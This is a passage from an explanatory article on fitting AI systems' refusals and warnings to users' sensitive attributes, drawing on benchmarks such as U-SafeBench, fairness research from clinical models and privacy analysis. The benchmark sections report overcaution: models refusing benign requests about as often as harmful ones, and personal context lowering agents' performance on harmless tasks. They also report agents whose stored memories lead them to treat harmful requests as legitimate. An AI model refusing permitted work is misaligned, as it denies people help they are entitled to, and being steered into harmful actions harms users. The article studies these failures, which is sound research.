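# Safety personalization that depends on sensitive identity attributes

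## What it means to fit an AI system's safety behaviour to who the user is

Safety personalization is the practice of changing an AI system's refusals, warnings, filters or referrals according to facts about the individual user. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on a language model, a program that learns from text how to continue a piece of writing and that its developer then trains to answer some requests and refuse others. Developers have mostly written refusal rules with no particular user in mind. Some now let the rules vary from person to person, and a number of researchers want them to vary with sensitive attributes such as religion, ethnicity, health or sexuality, whose exposure can bring discrimination or harm. A system can adapt to such an attribute only if it has that information about the user, so this kind of protection usually involves keeping a record of it.

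*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (Yeonjun In, Wonjoong Kim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with the question of how much zolpidem, a common sleeping pill, would be dangerous to take. The answer does a curious reader no harm and may help a parent sorting out the medicine cabinet, but it could feed suicidal thoughts in a person with depression. Doctors already treat people with depression differently. The drug's American label, in a copy on a U.S. Courts website, warns that depression or suicidal thinking may worsen and advises prescribing as few tablets as feasible.

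If the developer has to pick one rule for everybody, always giving the dose is too loose for the person at risk, while never giving it is too strict for the curious reader and for the many people with depression who ask for ordinary reasons. Declining a harmless request is called over-refusal. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this is a general fault of current training, which aims at an "average user" who doesn't closely resemble any real person.

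Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how the safety of AI advice depends on who receives it. They collected health and money advice from three leading models of 2025 and had another model score its safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once given a particular user's circumstances. The advice scored 5, or "safe", for the generic user and 5 to 6 for users with few vulnerabilities. For users with several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness, it scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe". Professionals in health and finance wrote the user profiles, but nobody checked the model's scores against expert ratings on any scale, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

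Yeonjun In's team built their examples into a benchmark called U-SafeBench, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing models. Its basic measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. Declining the zolpidem question counts in a model's favour if the user has depression and against it if the user is a healthy adult, so a single refusal rate over all users is a poor measure of a personalized system.

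### Identity, situation and stated preference

A system can fit its behaviour to a person's identity, their current situation, or a preference they have stated. Research papers often don't distinguish between these, though they differ a good deal in how much the system has to know about the person.

Identity covers lasting facts about a person, such as their faith, a diagnosis or their age. Personalization by age is already widely used. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT moves people into a stricter version if they give an age between 13 and 17, or if OpenAI's software estimates that they are under 18.

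A user's situation is what is happening to them now. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later conversation when there is a serious safety concern. The notes cover self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. They don't require a diagnosis. Someone who wrote last night that they could not go on, and who asks about zolpidem today, is in danger even if no doctor has diagnosed them with depression, while someone who has managed depression for years and is plotting a detective novel may not be. A note about last night is still health information, so relying on the user's situation means recording less about them, but the record could still harm them.

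A stated preference, such as "no gore", is a direct instruction about content or treatment that doesn't say who the user is or why they want it. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a film and game recommender that can act on such instructions. Its film filter starts from public ratings of each film, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), on five dimensions such as violence and frightening scenes. It weights the dimensions by what the user wants to avoid and scales the result to a risk between 0 and 1. For a viewer concerned only about violence, a film with a violence rating of 2 would get a risk of two thirds. Specific triggers, such as needles or suicide, set the risk to 1 regardless of the ratings. The filter can calculate all of this without knowing the user's reasons. Yet the project also has a language model infer sensitivities from conversation, and its examples of what a user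 profile might hold include a history of self-harm. That inferred history is a much more dangerous fact for a system to hold than a request for "no needles", which is enough for the filter to act on.

A user's identity alone seldom determines how risky an answer is. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, a 2026 paper on models that handle both images and text, argues that the risk comes from how attributes such as disability, substance use and emotional state interact with the setting in which the person has to make a decision.

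### What changes in the answer

If a system treats the zolpidem question as coming from someone at risk, it might refuse to name a dose, explain the drug's dangers without giving a dose, add a warning, or refer the user to a crisis line. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company trained models before GPT-5 either to comply fully or to refuse, while its newer training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, including refusals that offer a safer alternative.

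*PSG-Agent* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar scale for agents: allow, allow with safeguards, refuse but offer an alternative, and refuse. An agent is a language model that can plan tasks and carry them out with tools such as a web browser or a payment system. This matters for safety because a user still has to act on a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may order beer for a pregnant user as soon as she asks.

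Personalization can also make a system refuse less. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) presents identifying users under 18 partly as a way to "treat adults like adults". Personalization can also loosen safeguards by accident, and *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how innocent personal history in an agent's memory can lead it to treat a harmful request as legitimate. This is one reason to want a safety floor, meaning limits for every user that no profile or setting can relax. Gârbacea, who favours personalization, also wants one. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, bars personalization from overriding any principle above the "guideline" level.

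Tightening safety behaviour for users with a sensitive attribute also disadvantages them. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) found that personal context often lowered agents' scores on harmless tasks as well as on harmful ones.

### How the fact travels through the system

A system has to acquire a sensitive attribute before it can use it, and the simplest way is to ask. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) invites users in the United States to connect their medical records and Apple Health data. People who are asked can decline, and those who answer know what they have disclosed. But their answer creates a second copy of information that may previously have existed only in a clinic's files, or that only they knew. Asking also doesn't reliably bring out the facts that matter. When Kempermann and her co-authors included up to five facts about the user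 in each prompt, the gap in the scores did not fully close, even when professionals had picked the facts for their relevance to safety.

A system can also store sensitive details that people mention while asking about something else, such as a mosque, a boyfriend or a prescription. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reported on a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, most of which the system had created without being asked. This adds a further risk, because users may not know that the record exists.

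Inference also affects users who have disclosed nothing. ChatGPT estimates age from how long an account has existed, the hours at which someone uses it, patterns of use over time and any age the user has given, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*. Conversations reveal more. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) points out that separate disclosures may together reveal things the user did not expect. Inference therefore removes the option of keeping quiet, and it also introduces mistakes. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that models overgeneralize from limited evidence, and warns against treating inferred attributes as reliable memories unless someone verifies them and the user has control. A wrong inference can be about as dangerous as a correct one, for example when a database wrongly lists a man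 as gay in a place where people persecute gay men.

The system then stores the information as a memory entry, a note in ordinary language that anyone who opens the account can read. These notes sit alongside others that identify the person. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella found names in 14.6% of the memories in one collection and locations in 4.2%, and 29 of the locations were as specific as a postcode or address. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asks. The study that Tech Times UK covered nonetheless found that entries often held psychological or personal data.

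In PSG-Agent, one component reads the chat history and the current request and fills in fixed fields for demographics, health, psychological stability and emotional state. It uses what the user has said outright where possible, and otherwise infers a value or enters "unknown". It gives each entry a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a written justification, which makes the guesses easier to check. But storing this information in fixed fields rather than notes would also let anyone with access to a database of such profiles find every user with a given faith or diagnosis in one search.

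A system can also store information about a user as a numerical vector, a long list of numbers computed from text so that similar texts get similar lists. PSG-Agent uses vectors to find earlier cases that resemble the present user and request. Users cannot read a vector and so cannot spot errors in it, but a program that uses vectors to find similar people can also group them by what they have in common.

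A system's actions can reveal personal information even if it is stored privately. If a warning about mixing alcohol with antidepressants appears on a screen that a family shares, the family could learn that the user takes antidepressants. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 13 models and measured how often they brought up personal information unnecessarily. Performance on that measure worsened by 45.9% on average when profiles and stored memories were used. An agent exposes the information more widely if it shares it with a shop or booking site.

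Finally, the operator keeps the data or deletes it. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. OpenAI also schedules files from deleted projects for removal within 30 days, unless security or legal obligations require longer, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Turning memory off does not turn off the safety features that may draw on limited context from earlier chats, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Each of these rules has sensible reasons, but as long as the data exists, a thief can steal it, a court can demand it, and the company can repurpose it in ways the user never agreed to. A stored fact can also become more dangerous after the user discloses it, for instance when a government changes.

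### Why the four attributes are not alike

European law puts all four attributes in one protected class. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations, unless an exception applies, from processing biometric data used to identify someone, or data on health, genetics, race or ethnicity, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The European Commission calls these categories "sensitive". The four attributes have less in common, though, as reasons for changing an answer.

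A user's health often directly affects whether an answer is dangerous. PSG-Agent gives the example of an over-the-counter painkiller that a healthy adult can take for a headache but that may seriously harm someone who takes anticoagulants or has poor kidney function. The danger comes from the user's physical condition, and no change in their wishes or surroundings removes it. It is probably no coincidence that U-SafeBench draws its user profiles from medical conditions and criminal records and has no category for faith or sexuality. Even so, health can be a proxy for the fact that matters. In the zolpidem case, what matters is whether the person is thinking of suicide, and a diagnosis of depression is only a rough guide to that.

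Religion, ethnicity and sexuality are more often proxies. Hao and Xu's team mention non-halal food as something whose suitability depends on the user. Many Muslims do not keep halal strictly, and some people who are not Muslim avoid pork, so a system that goes by religion will get both groups wrong, while one that goes by a user's stated "no pork" will not. There are exceptions, such as inherited diseases whose risk varies with ancestry.

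In other cases the attribute matters because of what other people might do. A gay man who asks how to meet someone in a country that punishes homosexuality may need a warning about police entrapment that another user would not. The danger depends on where he is and who is watching. But an assistant that remembers his sexuality in order to warn him starts a list of gay users, which the people he has to fear would most like to have.

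Using a sensitive attribute is therefore justified only if it prevents enough harm that the system could not have prevented by attending to the situation, following a stated preference or being stricter with everyone. That benefit has to outweigh the harm that can come from acquiring, storing, revealing and keeping the attribute, as well as the worse answers that some people get once the system has it. The benefits and harms fall largely on the same people, and there is no reason to expect the balance to be the same for a kidney patient as for a gay man in a country hostile to gay people.

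## When knowing a sensitive attribute can make a user safer: the theory

In decision theory, information is worth having only if it could change what someone does and the change improves the expected outcome. The same applies to sensitive attributes. If an assistant would answer a user's question about tax returns the same way whatever their religion, knowing their religion cannot make that answer safer, however much it reveals about them.

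An attribute can make predictions much more accurate without changing many decisions. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) compared the recommendations that patients would get with and without race in American risk models for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Leaving race out distorted the risk estimates substantially for some groups, yet between 95% and 98% of people got the same recommendation either way. A recommendation changes only for someone whose risk is close to the threshold for acting. For that person, screening or treatment does about as much harm as good, so a wrong recommendation does little net harm. The percentages are illustrative, because the team assumed that the models with race were accurate and produced the others by averaging race out, but the reasoning applies to any decision whose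 threshold is set where benefits and harms roughly balance.

### A condition for collecting an attribute

Suppose a developer is deciding whether its assistant should collect some attribute. Five quantities matter, each an average per user:

- H₀ is the expected harm when the assistant works only from the request, the conversation and any preferences the user has stated. Harm here includes needless refusals as well as dangerous answers.
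- H₁ is the expected harm if the assistant also knew the attribute and never got it wrong. The gain from the attribute is G = H₀ − H₁.
- W is the extra harm from getting the attribute wrong, both for people who don't have it and for people whom the system misses.
- p is the probability that someone exposes the record or repurposes it while it exists.
- L is the loss to the user if that happens.

Collecting the attribute is worthwhile only if

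G > W + p × L

The developer can reduce W and p but has little control over L, which depends mostly on the attribute and on where the user lives. Asking users about the attribute usually gives a smaller W than guessing it, although some people will not answer truthfully. Deleting records early reduces p. If the chance of exposure is a steady 1% a year, a record kept for ten years has a 9.6% chance of exposure, while one kept for thirty days has less than a 0.1% chance.

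The condition leaves out the harm that asking the question can do. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an American doctor describes the prompt "Black, White, or other?" appearing on the screen at the end of a careful consultation, and the awkwardness of having to guess the patient's race or ask about it. If asking makes people trust the system less, that loss of trust also belongs on the right-hand side of the condition.

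### A worked example with 1,000 users

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users who ask an assistant how much of a sleeping pill would be dangerous, 50 (5%) have a condition that makes a plain answer risky for them. The assistant has a detector that infers the condition from conversation. It flags 80% of users with the condition (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of users without it unflagged (its specificity).

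The detector flags 40 of the 50 people with the condition and 95 of the 950 people without it, so only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are right. It is wrong about most of the people it flags, despite seeming quite accurate, because people without the condition far outnumber those with it.

Whether that is acceptable depends on how the assistant responds to a flagged user. Suppose a protective response does 100 units of good for a user with the condition. For a user without it, suppose the same response does 1 unit of harm if it is a helpline link, 10 if it is an answer that explains the danger but leaves out the dose, and 50 if it is a refusal. These values are invented, and giving all three responses the same benefit probably overstates the benefit of a refusal, since a user who is refused may look for the answer elsewhere.

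| Response | Cost per user without the condition | Net benefit if only flagged users get it | Net benefit if everyone gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline link | 1 | 3,905 | 4,050 |
| Explanation without the dose | 10 | 3,050 | −4,500 |
| Refusal | 50 | −750 | −42,500 |

Showing the helpline link to flagged users does more good than harm, but showing it to everyone does slightly better because it also reaches the 10 people the detector missed. For a response that does so little harm, the developer has no reason to infer the condition. Refusing flagged users does more harm than good. The detector is useful only for a response between these two, one that would do too much harm if given to everyone but whose benefit to correctly flagged users outweighs the harm from 95 mistakes.

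Medical researchers call this kind of calculation decision curve analysis. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) explains it with prostate biopsies. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one serious cancer is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy, and should therefore biopsy patients whose risk is above 10%. In the sleeping-pill example, a flagged user has a 30% chance of having the condition and an unflagged user a 1.2% chance. The detector is useful only for responses whose risk threshold lies between those two figures. People will disagree about the threshold for a refusal. Refusing flagged users does more good than harm if protecting one person at risk is worth more than about 2.4 wrongful refusals, and some people would put the figure far higher.

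In the terms of the condition, the middle response's benefit of 3,050 units is G minus W. G is the 5,000 units that perfect knowledge would have been worth across the 1,000 users. W is 1,950, the sum of a 1,000-unit loss from the 10 missed people and a 950-unit loss from the 95 wrong flags. If 20 of the 50 people had already told the assistant to be careful with them about medicines, the detector could help only the other 30. It would find 24 of them, and the benefit would fall to 1,450. The gain therefore has to be measured from what stated preferences already achieve.

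If the system stores only the 135 flags and each has a 2% chance of exposure, a loss of 200 units per exposed person reduces the expected total by 540 units, and the detector is still worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile once the loss per exposed person exceeds about 1,130 units, or eleven times the benefit of one correct flag. The 95 people with a false record can also suffer this loss.

It may be impossible to put numbers on p and L. Vickers and his co-authors suggest asking instead how many people one would be willing to test, with a perfect test, to find a single case. A developer who would examine at most 50 people's conversations for signs of a diagnosis in order to protect one of them should subtract one fiftieth of a correct flag per user, or 20 per 1,000 users. The middle response is worth 30.5 correct flags per 1,000, so it would pass. A developer whose limit is 30 people should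 subtract about 33 per 1,000, which is more than the response is worth, and so should not run the detector.

Real detectors of suicide risk do worse than the one in the example. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* and found sensitivities of 45% to 82% and specificities of 91% to 95%. Only 6% to 17% of the flags were right. That share depends heavily on how rare the outcome is. They calculated that flags from a detector slightly better than the one in the example would be right about 66% of the time among people who had recently left hospital after self-harm, but only 0.1% of the time when predicting suicide in the general population. They concluded that the algorithms were too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment, and recommended that hospitals assess the needs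 of every patient who arrives after self-harm. These algorithms mostly forecast events months ahead from health records, whereas an assistant that reads "I want to die tonight" has much more direct evidence.

### Testing whether every group gains

The condition above concerns averages, so a system could meet it by helping one group a great deal while harming another. In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) proposed two tests that rule this out. R_g(h) is the error rate of a model h on group g, h₀ is a generic model that ignores group membership, and h_g is the model the system uses for group g.

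Rationality requires R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) for every group g, so each group does at least as well with its personalized model as with the generic one. Envy-freeness requires R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_k) for every other group k, so no group would do better with another group's model. If an assistant fails the first test for people with depression, they would get better help by not mentioning their depression. If it fails the second for gay users, they would get better help by claiming to be straight.

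Ustun and his co-authors also built a procedure to satisfy both tests. It starts with one model for everybody, then splits people by an attribute such as age or sex and trains a separate model for each group. It discards any set of models that fails the tests on data held back from training. On five datasets, covering income, re-arrest, violent re-arrest, sleep apnoea and lung cancer, the main version of the procedure produced no statistically significant violations. Training a separate standard model for every group violated the tests on three of the five, partly because some groups were small, and a model trained on too few people can easily be worse than one trained on everybody.

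The standard way of adding group attributes to a model often harms some groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained models on six clinical datasets and found that on four of them, adding the attributes this way made at least one group significantly worse off. In one screening model for sleep apnoea, adding age and sex cut the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but that improvement hid harm to some groups. Women under 30 gained a lot, while the error rate rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

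They explain the problem with an invented dataset of 101 patients, in which all 25 young men and all 25 older women are ill, while all 24 young women and all 27 older men are healthy. A generic model predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 mistakes. A standard personalized model adds together one adjustment for being young and another for being female. It learns that both raise the risk, so it predicts that every young woman is ill. Total mistakes fall to 24, but all of them are for young women, whom the generic model always classified correctly.

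The team also audited a model that uses sex and race to predict death among critically ill patients with kidney injury. Including these attributes lowered overall error by 1.4 percentage points, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and by 1.9 points for men whose race the data listed as "other". Men in the "other" category would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race. A developer can fix failures like these by giving the affected groups the generic model, and may then not need to ask them for the attribute. No single training method avoided the failures on every dataset, and the team concludes that the most reliable approach is to check for them.

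Checking that every group gains gets difficult quickly as attributes are added. With k yes-or-no attributes there are 2ᵏ groups, so 19 attributes produce 524,288. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues, in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, proved that with 19 or more such attributes nobody could reliably verify a gain for every group, even with data on all eight billion people alive, unless they made further assumptions about the data. Small gains can be unverifiable with far fewer attributes. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, used only age and race, each with two values, to predict whether some 13,000 hospital patients would stay longer than three days. They asked whether every group gained at least 0.2 percentage points in accuracy. In the worst case, any test would be wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for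 a coin toss. Larger gains are easier to confirm, but an assistant could easily accumulate a profile with dozens of fields, which would create far too many groups for anyone to check each one.

Both fairness tests assume that people want more accurate predictions, in which case, Suriyakumar and her co-authors point out, people who report truthfully get the best expected result. That assumption may not hold for safety, because a user who is thinking of suicide may want the dose. The model for healthy users would better satisfy what that user wants at the time, but with more expected harm. A safety system should presumably be judged by expected harm, but then passing the tests no longer gives everyone a reason to be truthful. The tests also don't measure the risk of leaks. Suriyakumar and her co-authors accept that people may still withhold an attribute because the gain is too small, and they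 describe the tests as minimum requirements, not a "rubber stamp" for consent.

### Letting people decide for themselves

A developer has to use averages for p and L, but a user often knows much more about their own case, such as whether a relative reads their phone. In *Participatory Personalization in Classification*, Joren, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) designed prediction systems that let each person decide which attributes to report. For person i, the value of reporting a set of attributes r is u(r) = b(r) − c(r), where b is the benefit from a better prediction and c is their cost of disclosure, which never falls as they disclose more. Each person reports the attributes that make u largest, which may be none.

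For this to work, people who opt out must do at least as well as they would with a generic model, and people who opt in must expect to do better than if they had said less. The system shows people the expected improvement before they answer and drops any question whose answer doesn't reliably help. In a model that predicts death in intensive care, a patient over 30 who has reported having HIV sees that giving their age should cut the error rate by 21.5 percentage points. A younger patient with HIV wouldn't benefit from giving their age, so the system doesn't offer that option.

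Joren's team tested the design on six clinical datasets. The version that collects attributes one at a time had a lower error rate than the standard personalized models on all six, and it collected between 58% and 92% of the attributes those models required. On the lung cancer data, a simpler version that collected neither age nor sex had an error rate of 19.5%, against 19.6% for a standard model that required both from everyone.

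However, much of the improvement in accuracy came from using several models rather than from giving people a choice. On the sleep apnoea data, letting people opt out reduced the error rate from 29.1% to 28.9%, while using several models brought it down to 24.1%. One group was still significantly worse off on one dataset. The experiments simulated people who disclose whenever it helps them at all, and studies with real users remain future work.

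The results are worse for systems that guess when people decline to answer. On five of the six datasets, when the team filled in missing attributes from similar patients, at least one group did significantly worse than with a generic model. On one intensive-care dataset, a wrong guess could raise a group's error rate by 4.6 points.

Even if a system doesn't guess a user's attributes, leaving one out can reveal something about it. If only patients over 30 gain from stating their age, anyone who sees that a patient left it out can suspect that the patient is younger. Similarly, if an assistant offered a special safety mode only to gay users, turning it on would disclose that the user is gay. An option that many kinds of people have reasons to choose reveals much less.

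### Proxies and stereotypes

All these tests treat a group as a unit, but people within a group differ. An image filter might hide pictures of the Prophet Muhammad from users whom the system has recorded as Muslim. Suppose 60 out of 100 such users want this and 40 don't, perhaps because they study Persian painting or don't mind the pictures. If each of the 60 gains as much as each of the 40 loses, the group is better off on balance and the filter passes the rationality test, even though it makes the product worse for 40 people. Ustun and his co-authors acknowledge that their guarantees reflect the preferences of the majority of each group.

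*Envy-Free Classification* (2018) sets a stricter standard, under which no individual may prefer someone else's outcome to their own. The filter fails this standard because each of the 40 would rather have what non-Muslim users have. A system that uses only group attributes can seldom meet it, because it treats otherwise similar members of a group alike. A system could meet it by letting people say which images they want to avoid, just as a request for "no pork" works better than a record of someone's religion.

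A proxy such as religion becomes a stereotype when the system treats a tendency in the group as a fact about each member. The same 40 people then get the wrong treatment in every conversation, and they may already be tired of others assuming what they believe. The system can also produce evidence for its own assumption, because users can't click on pictures they aren't shown.

Researchers have argued most over the example of race in medicine. Suriyakumar and her co-authors warn that race may stand in for social conditions that affect health, and that a model which includes it can act as a "smoke screen", making health differences look like a fixed property of the patient and so excusing inaction on their causes. Coots and her co-authors mention the worry that such models reinforce biological determinism and stigma. Partly for these reasons, American medicine has largely replaced race-adjusted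 estimates of kidney function, and the American Heart Association has published heart-risk equations that omit race.

Sometimes only a proxy is available. A user may not know whether they carry an inherited disease that is more common among people with their ancestry, so asking about the disease itself would not help. The 1,000-user example suggests that such weak evidence can justify adding a sentence about a test the user might want, which does little harm if the guess is wrong, but would very rarely justify withholding an answer.

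### The harm from ignoring an attribute

Leaving out a sensitive attribute can also harm people. A model that ignores group membership fits the most common pattern in its data, and Ustun and his co-authors give an extreme example. Two groups, of 604 and 600 people, have opposite patterns of risk. A single model trained on everyone follows the slightly larger group, so it is wrong about a third of that group and two thirds of the other. Separate models would be wrong about only a third of each. Forcing the single model to be equally accurate for both groups makes it wrong about half of each, which is worse for both than using separate models.

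The economist Charles Manski applies a similar argument to medicine. His *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment* (2021) concludes that ignoring race would harm patients of every race, since doctors who know more about a patient can predict risks better and so make better decisions. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) defends this view against the objection that race is a social construct and not a cause of disease, arguing that a predictor needs only to be associated with the outcome. That seems right about prediction, but it doesn't address worries about trust, stigma or what happens to the record, which arise from collecting the attribute however well it predicts.

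Diabetes screening illustrates the kind of harm Manski has in mind, which falls on a minority whose risks differ from the average. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) used survey data on about 18,000 American adults. Among Asian Americans whose risk was 1% according to a model based on age and body mass index, about 2% had diabetes. Screening is usually worthwhile above 1.5%, so relying on the model would lead some of them to miss worthwhile screening. Adding family history, income and other facts to the model did not remove the error.

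Still, the benefit of correcting it was small. Adding ethnicity to the model left the advice unchanged for 84% of Asian Americans, and those whose advice changed were mostly near the threshold. If a screening costs $100 in money and trouble, the correction was worth less than $8 per Asian American and about $1.50 per person overall. The authors conclude that if there are important reasons to avoid using race, such as a loss of trust in medicine, the clinical benefit may not be enough to justify it. They assumed that finding diabetes is worth the same for every group, and the case for using race gets stronger if it isn't.

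The case for using a sensitive attribute also gets stronger when help is scarce. In their later paper, Coots and her co-authors imagined that only the quarter of patients at highest risk of cardiovascular disease could have statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. The cut-off then excludes many people who would clearly benefit, so mistakes about who is above it matter more. For Black patients, using race was worth the equivalent of about 80 correct treatments per 10,000 people. Without rationing, the figure was at most 17 for any group and any of the three diseases. An assistant can show a helpline link to any number of users, but if it passes the most worrying conversations to a small team of human counsellors, it is rationing their time. Underestimating the risk for one minority would then push its members down the queue, so a sensitive attribute might be worth collecting for this purpose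 even if it was not worth collecting to decide who sees the link.

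## Experiments that give the model the user's attributes

Researchers can measure how much a sensitive attribute improves a model's answers by sending the same request with and without a description of the user, or with descriptions of different users, and comparing the answers. Most of these experiments put the description in the prompt, so the model has correct information that nobody had to ask for, guess or store. The results are therefore closer to the gain G in the condition above than to the net benefit of a real system.

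### Models from 2024 and earlier made little use of a profile

Yeonjun In and colleagues built U-SafeBench, which counts a response as unsafe for a specific user only if it fulfils the request and is safe for the general population but creates a risk for people in a particular group. A model counts as safe only if it recognizes such cases and refuses.

The benchmark has 1,507 harmful instructions, 429 benign ones and 157 user profiles of a few words each, such as a diagnosis of gout or a criminal record for arson. For some instructions, annotators matched profiles to risky questions from an existing collection. GPT-4o wrote others for people to check, and the team produced the rest from a template for buying products that people with a given condition should avoid. To turn a harmful instruction into a benign one, the team replaced the profile with that of a healthy adult man with no criminal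 record. A small language model judged whether each response was a refusal and agreed with human annotators on 92 of 100 responses.

The team tested 18 models, the newest from late 2024. On average, the models refused 18.6% of the harmful instructions and 18.4% of the benign ones, so telling them that the user was at risk seems to have made almost no difference to their average refusal rate. This comparison is rough because the benign set may contain a different mix of requests. Google's Gemma 2 27B refused 38% of benign instructions and only 17% of harmful ones, which would be odd if the two sets had similar requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, refusing 63.8% of harmful instructions and 30.5% of benign ones.

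The models did especially badly as agents. They refused 43.1% of harmful questions but only 9.9% of harmful agent tasks, such as buying beer for someone with gout. Llama Guard, Meta's family of models trained to detect harmful content, refused about 5% of harmful instructions overall. This is not very surprising, since an order for beer looks harmless unless one considers who will drink it.

Safety scores also depended on where the profile appeared. When the team moved it from the user's own message to the system message, which holds a developer's background instructions, the average score fell from 18.6% to 12.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by half, to 32.2%. An assistant that gets a stored profile as background might therefore protect people less than one whose users mention their condition when they ask.

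The scores are also low partly because the benchmark counts only refusals as successes. A model that warns someone with gout about beer and then helps order it gets no credit for the warning. Some labels are hard to defend. The failures listed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet include telling a person with a theft conviction about legal ways to sell used electronics, and explaining how drug testing works to a person with a record of drug use. Many people would consider these good answers, and refusing to give them would make it harder for people with a criminal record to live within the law. A score of 100% on U-SafeBench would therefore not be desirable, but a model that scores 18.6% still has many real failures.

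In's team suspected that the models found it too hard to work out what a profile implied while also writing an answer. They therefore had the model first list what it should avoid saying or doing for this user, then answer the request with that list in its prompt. This is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer. Across the 15 general-purpose models, the average safety score rose from 21.3% to 28.0%, while helpfulness fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the third-largest safety gain in percentage points, behind Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o-mini, rising from 63.8% to 83.5%, and it also became more helpful. Four models became less safe, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, which fell from 46.2% to 39.7%.

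### What newer models do with a profile

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of U-SafeBench on current models, so the evidence on what has changed is indirect. On *CAREBench* (2026), a child safety benchmark, GPT-5.4 failed on 58.0% of prompts and Claude Fable 5 on 2.3%. But these overall failure rates don't measure how much a model gains from knowing who is asking.

Two benchmarks from 2026 compare answers with and without a profile. *CASTLE* (Jia, Lan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on students aged 7 to 22. It contains 92,908 scenarios in Chinese and English, each with a question and a profile of the student who asks it. The profiles cover 14 attributes, including age, gender, personality, emotional state, recent success or failure, and whether the student believes that ability can grow. The scenarios span 15 kinds of risk, from academic pressure to emotional dependence on AI. The motivating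 example is a sympathetic reply that would calm most students but could seriously harm one who is inclined to drop out.

The researchers tested 18 models and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the answers from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the student. When the models were given only the question, none averaged above 2.5. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest, at 2.42 in Chinese and 2.02 in English, while GPT-5.2 scored 2.00 and 1.75. Adding the student's profile raised the scores of the models they compared in all 15 areas of risk, to above 3 in several.

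Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the four models that generated the scenarios. It also graded the answers and ranked first. Its grades correlated well with those of human experts (0.83), but it may still have favoured its own answers. The ranking of models is therefore less reliable than the finding that profiles help.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* applied a similar design to models that handle both images and text. The researchers built 5,181 scenarios from 584 real photographs, covering 12 areas such as health, finance and caregiving. In one, a user shows the model a picture of baklava and asks about it without mentioning their nut allergy. The model sees the picture and the question, but only the evaluators see the user's profile, which covers 12 attributes such as health, disability and emotional state.

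The eight models tested, including GPT-5, answered directly 86% to 99% of the time instead of asking for more information. No model scored above 2.6 out of 5 in any area without the profile, and all improved substantially with it. The researchers conclude that the models can give safer answers but rarely detect that they lack a fact they need. In U-SafeBench, by contrast, models had the fact and mostly didn't use it.

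Part of the improvement in both studies comes from the scoring. The judges know the user's profile and reward answers tailored to it, which a model without the profile could produce only by luck. An answer that mentions the user's condition might also score higher for fit without being any safer. Neither study counted how many people would have come to harm, so a one-point rise cannot be converted into a value for G.

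The image study also found that changing a photograph from cheerful to gloomy affected the safety scores more than making the same change in the wording of the question, so a pleasant picture may lead a model to underreact to a worrying question. To find out why, the researchers copied internal values between two runs of a model that differed only in the image. They found that information from the image entered the model's representation of the text early and shaped the answer from there. They argue that this makes the problem hard to correct later in the computation.

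Their solution is PRISM, a small separate program that examines the picture and the question before the main model answers and predicts whether a safe answer needs more information about the user. Given one request that needs more information and one that doesn't, PRISM would rank the first as more likely to need it about 98% of the time. Models asked to make the same judgement scored 76% to 82%. The training and test data came from much the same process, so PRISM would probably do worse with real users. Still, it does not need a user profile, and a system using it could wait to ask about an allergy until somebody asked about food.

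### Training a model to use the facts

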